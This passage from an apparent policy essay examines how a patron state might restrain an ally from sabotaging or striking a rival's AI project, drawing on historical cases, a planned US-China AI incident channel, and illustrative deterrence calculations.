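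A patron that can't secure limits on the rival's project might promise to act itself if the project reaches a stated threshold. Bush made Olmert a weaker offer in 2007, which kept force in reserve but set no date. American officials seem to have done much the same with Israel in October 2026. According to the CNN report, they urged Israel to wait and signalled that joint operations against Iran could follow soon, and Israel delayed its plans until after the American midterm elections. The elections passed without a joint attack. By late November Trump was talking of waiting until the new year, and an official told the Associated Press that Israel had been "a step away" from attacking.

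The American signal may have delayed an attack by several weeks, but its effect seems to have worn off once the expected date passed. A client watching a rival's AI project might lose patience faster, because every month of waiting could put the rival further ahead.

A firm threshold would deal with that problem but create the one Vance saw in Seoul, where an automatic pledge would have let someone else decide when the United States went to war. The client might also exaggerate evidence that the rival had reached the threshold. The patron could reduce this danger by choosing a threshold that both allies can observe, such as the rival expelling inspectors or starting up a data centre above a certain size. Such events are poor measures of how capable the AI is, so the pledge might cover the wrong event. An observable threshold would still be better than one the allies could not agree the rival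 had crossed.

The pledge also commits the patron to an attack it may think foolish. A patron that would not strike when the threshold is crossed should not promise to, because the client will probably attack anyway once the patron breaks its promise, and will then have less reason to trust its patron.

### Deciding together

A rule that neither ally may attack without the other's agreement would resemble the 1954 notes with Taiwan, which helped Washington hold Chiang back by stalling. But a client that could sabotage an AI project alone would want much more than Chiang did in exchange for accepting such a rule.

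The client might accept the rule if it also bound the patron. The client would then have a say over American sabotage that could provoke Chinese retaliation against it. Koo asked for such a say in 1954 and did not get it. A great power would dislike this, but it might agree to consult the client about its own operations, or to seek consent for those that used the client's territory.

The allies would also have to decide what counted as an attack. Spies who enter a rival's networks to steal information can often use the same access to destroy data. If the rule covered only destruction, the client could still prepare everything in advance, but most intelligence agencies would reject a rule that covered all spying. NATO does not try to solve this problem centrally, and its members keep control of their own offensive cyber operations.

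A joint group of analysts may be easier to agree on than a veto. If experts from both countries saw the same evidence about the rival's project, their governments would at least be arguing from the same facts. The client would also have to reveal some of what it knew and feared, which would give the patron earlier warning. The risk is that such a group could help plan an attack. The group that McCone and Chiang's son set up in 1963 was meant to find a plan of attack that both governments could accept.

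### Warning the rival

An American president could assure China that the United States would not support an ally's attack on a Chinese AI project, much as Cabot did in 1962 about an attack from Taiwan. The president may soon have a special channel for doing so. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced that the two countries would set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). They also established a Super Intelligence Dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits.

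The announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not say which incidents would justify using it or what each side would disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In November Bessent said the two countries were establishing the channel so that either could promptly warn the other about serious incidents, which suggests that they were still building it. His remarks appear in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

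The experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagree somewhat about what the channel would be for. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country without permission. He says both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be to justify using the channel. Melanie Sisson of Brookings also includes deliberate attacks that use AI. If the channel covers those, a patron could use it to say it had not ordered a client's cyberattack. Nobody has publicly proposed using it to warn a rival before an ally attacks.

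In such a warning, the patron might say only that it opposes any attack and will not take part, which would make the rival less likely to blame the patron or to attack first. The patron could also reveal the client's plans, which would lower s by letting the rival move its equipment or close a gap in its defences. But that might get the client's agents killed, and the rival might respond by attacking the client. Few governments would trust the patron again, so revealing the plans makes sense only when the patron expects the strike to start a much larger war.

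The rival may not believe the assurance. In February 2026, a day before the war with Iran began, Trump said he had not decided whether to attack, though he had already ordered the strikes. Chinese leaders who remember this could take an American denial as cover for a joint attack. A public refusal is somewhat more convincing, because it embarrasses both allies if the patron reverses it. When Trump told Axios on 29 November that he had not given Netanyahu a green light, Iran could read it too. But Trump also kept American forces ready to resume major operations, so Iran had good reason to stay alert.

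### Would the conditions for restraint hold?

The argument that a patron could restrain this client assumes that the client needs something the patron controls, that the patron learns of the plan in time and is willing to accept the consequences of acting, and that the client believes a substitute for the strike will come soon enough.

The first assumption is more likely to hold for an open attack than for covert sabotage. After sabotage, the client might not need anything from the patron right away, though it could still lose the rest of the alliance.

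The kind of attack also affects whether the patron finds out in time. Washington heard about Netanyahu's plan in 2026 because he needed its help, but a client that needs no help has no such reason to reveal its plan. The patron is therefore least likely to hear about the attacks it is worst placed to stop. It may still learn of them by spying on its ally or from officials who oppose the plan, as Bonesteel did from South Korean generals, but an attack by a small team of hackers involves far fewer people than one by an army.

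A patron's willingness to act is also doubtful, because every useful penalty hurts it too, whether by exposing shared networks or by costing its companies sales. It might also benefit from the strike. A patron racing the same rival could be pleased to see someone else damage the rival's project, much as Kennedy was tempted by a commando raid on China's nuclear sites. A client that senses this will expect a mild punishment. The patron can make its threat more believable by telling its own agencies in advance how to respond if the client attacks, and letting the client know it has done so.

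The assumption about a substitute is the weakest at present. Nobody is offering verified limits on advanced AI projects, and the client would have to trust a patron's promise to act later. If the client thinks it has only months, it may reject even a sincere offer. A patron can sometimes restrain a client without offering a substitute if its threat to withdraw protection is frightening enough, but the calculation shows how quickly that threat fails when the client fears for its survival.

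So a patron seems to have a reasonable chance of stopping a dependent ally from launching an open military attack, but a poor chance of stopping a capable and frightened ally from committing sabotage. To prevent sabotage, the patron would probably do best to begin years earlier, by sharing intelligence and giving the ally a secure stake in the patron's own AI, since it can't rely on a late warning.

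### The case for letting the ally strike

A coalition that holds back its most aggressive member may frighten the rival less, and research on alliances gives this objection some support. Leeds, who co-wrote the model of concessions discussed earlier, found that alliances deter better when the allies' foreign policies are similar, according to Rice University's *Allies' military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015). She suggests that a challenger is then more confident that an ally will want to fight for the target. A public quarrel about whether to attack would make the challenger less confident of that.

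The study is about protecting an ally from attack, whereas the coalition here wants to deter a rival from building something. The study also found that treaties that provide for peacetime military coordination are better deterrents. A joint-decision rule might therefore strengthen the coalition in one respect even if a quarrel weakened it in another.

A better version of the objection is that restraining allies reduces the number of possible attackers the rival faces. Suppose the rival thinks that, if it keeps racing, there is a 30 per cent chance that the patron will attack and a 20 per cent chance that each of two allies will. If the three decide independently, the chance that at least one attacks is 55 per cent, and restraining the allies cuts it to 30 per cent.

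The rival's gain from stopping also matters. Suppose a careful government has a 5 per cent chance of attacking by mistake after the rival stops, while a reckless ally is as likely to attack as before.

| Coalition | Chance of attack if the rival races | Chance of attack if it stops | Reduction from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patron restrains both allies | 30% | 5% | 25 points |
| Both allies are free to act, and careful | 55% | 14% | 41 points |
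| Both allies are free to act, and reckless | 55% | 39% | 16 points |

With these invented numbers, letting careful allies act gives the rival more reason to stop, although it nearly triples the chance of an attack on a rival that has already stopped. Letting reckless allies act gives the rival less reason to stop than restraining them would. A client set on striking whatever the rival does therefore weakens the deterrence that MAIM's supporters hope for. The objection to restraint is much stronger for a client that would call off its attack if the rival gave way. A patron might reasonably leave such a client some freedom while insisting on strict standards of evidence.

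When each ally decides for itself, the decision to attack also tends to fall to the one most likely to be wrong. If several governments see the same unclear signs and any of them can attack alone, the most alarmed one decides for all of them, even if the others have read the signs correctly. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

But the most alarmed ally may be right. Many people think Olmert was, because the Islamic State later seized the area around al-Kibar and might have captured the reactor if Israel had not destroyed it. Bush could not have foreseen that in 2007, but Olmert had good reason not to want a reactor in Syria, whoever controlled it.

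Whether an attack on an AI project would benefit the whole coalition depends on harms that the client may leave out. In the starting example, the strike gains the client 40 and costs it 15. If the fighting would cost the patron and other countries a further 60, the total cost is 75 and the coalition should want to stop the strike. But if everyone shares the danger and the stakes are really 300, the gain is 120 and the client is right to want to strike. The disagreement is then about how dangerous the project is and whether a strike would end it or only delay it.

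The evidence supports the patron on the second point, because a developer with copies of its model could probably rebuild. A failed attack may also leave the rival more determined and better defended, which would make a later attack harder if the danger turned out to be real. Waiting also makes a later attack harder if the rival is already protecting its sites, so delay is not always the cautious choice.

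The patron should also consider that it might be wrong, especially since its own AI project gives it an interest in the answer. It could tell the client what evidence would change its mind, and have people outside its AI programme judge that evidence. A client that thinks no evidence would persuade its patron has little reason to consult it before attacking.
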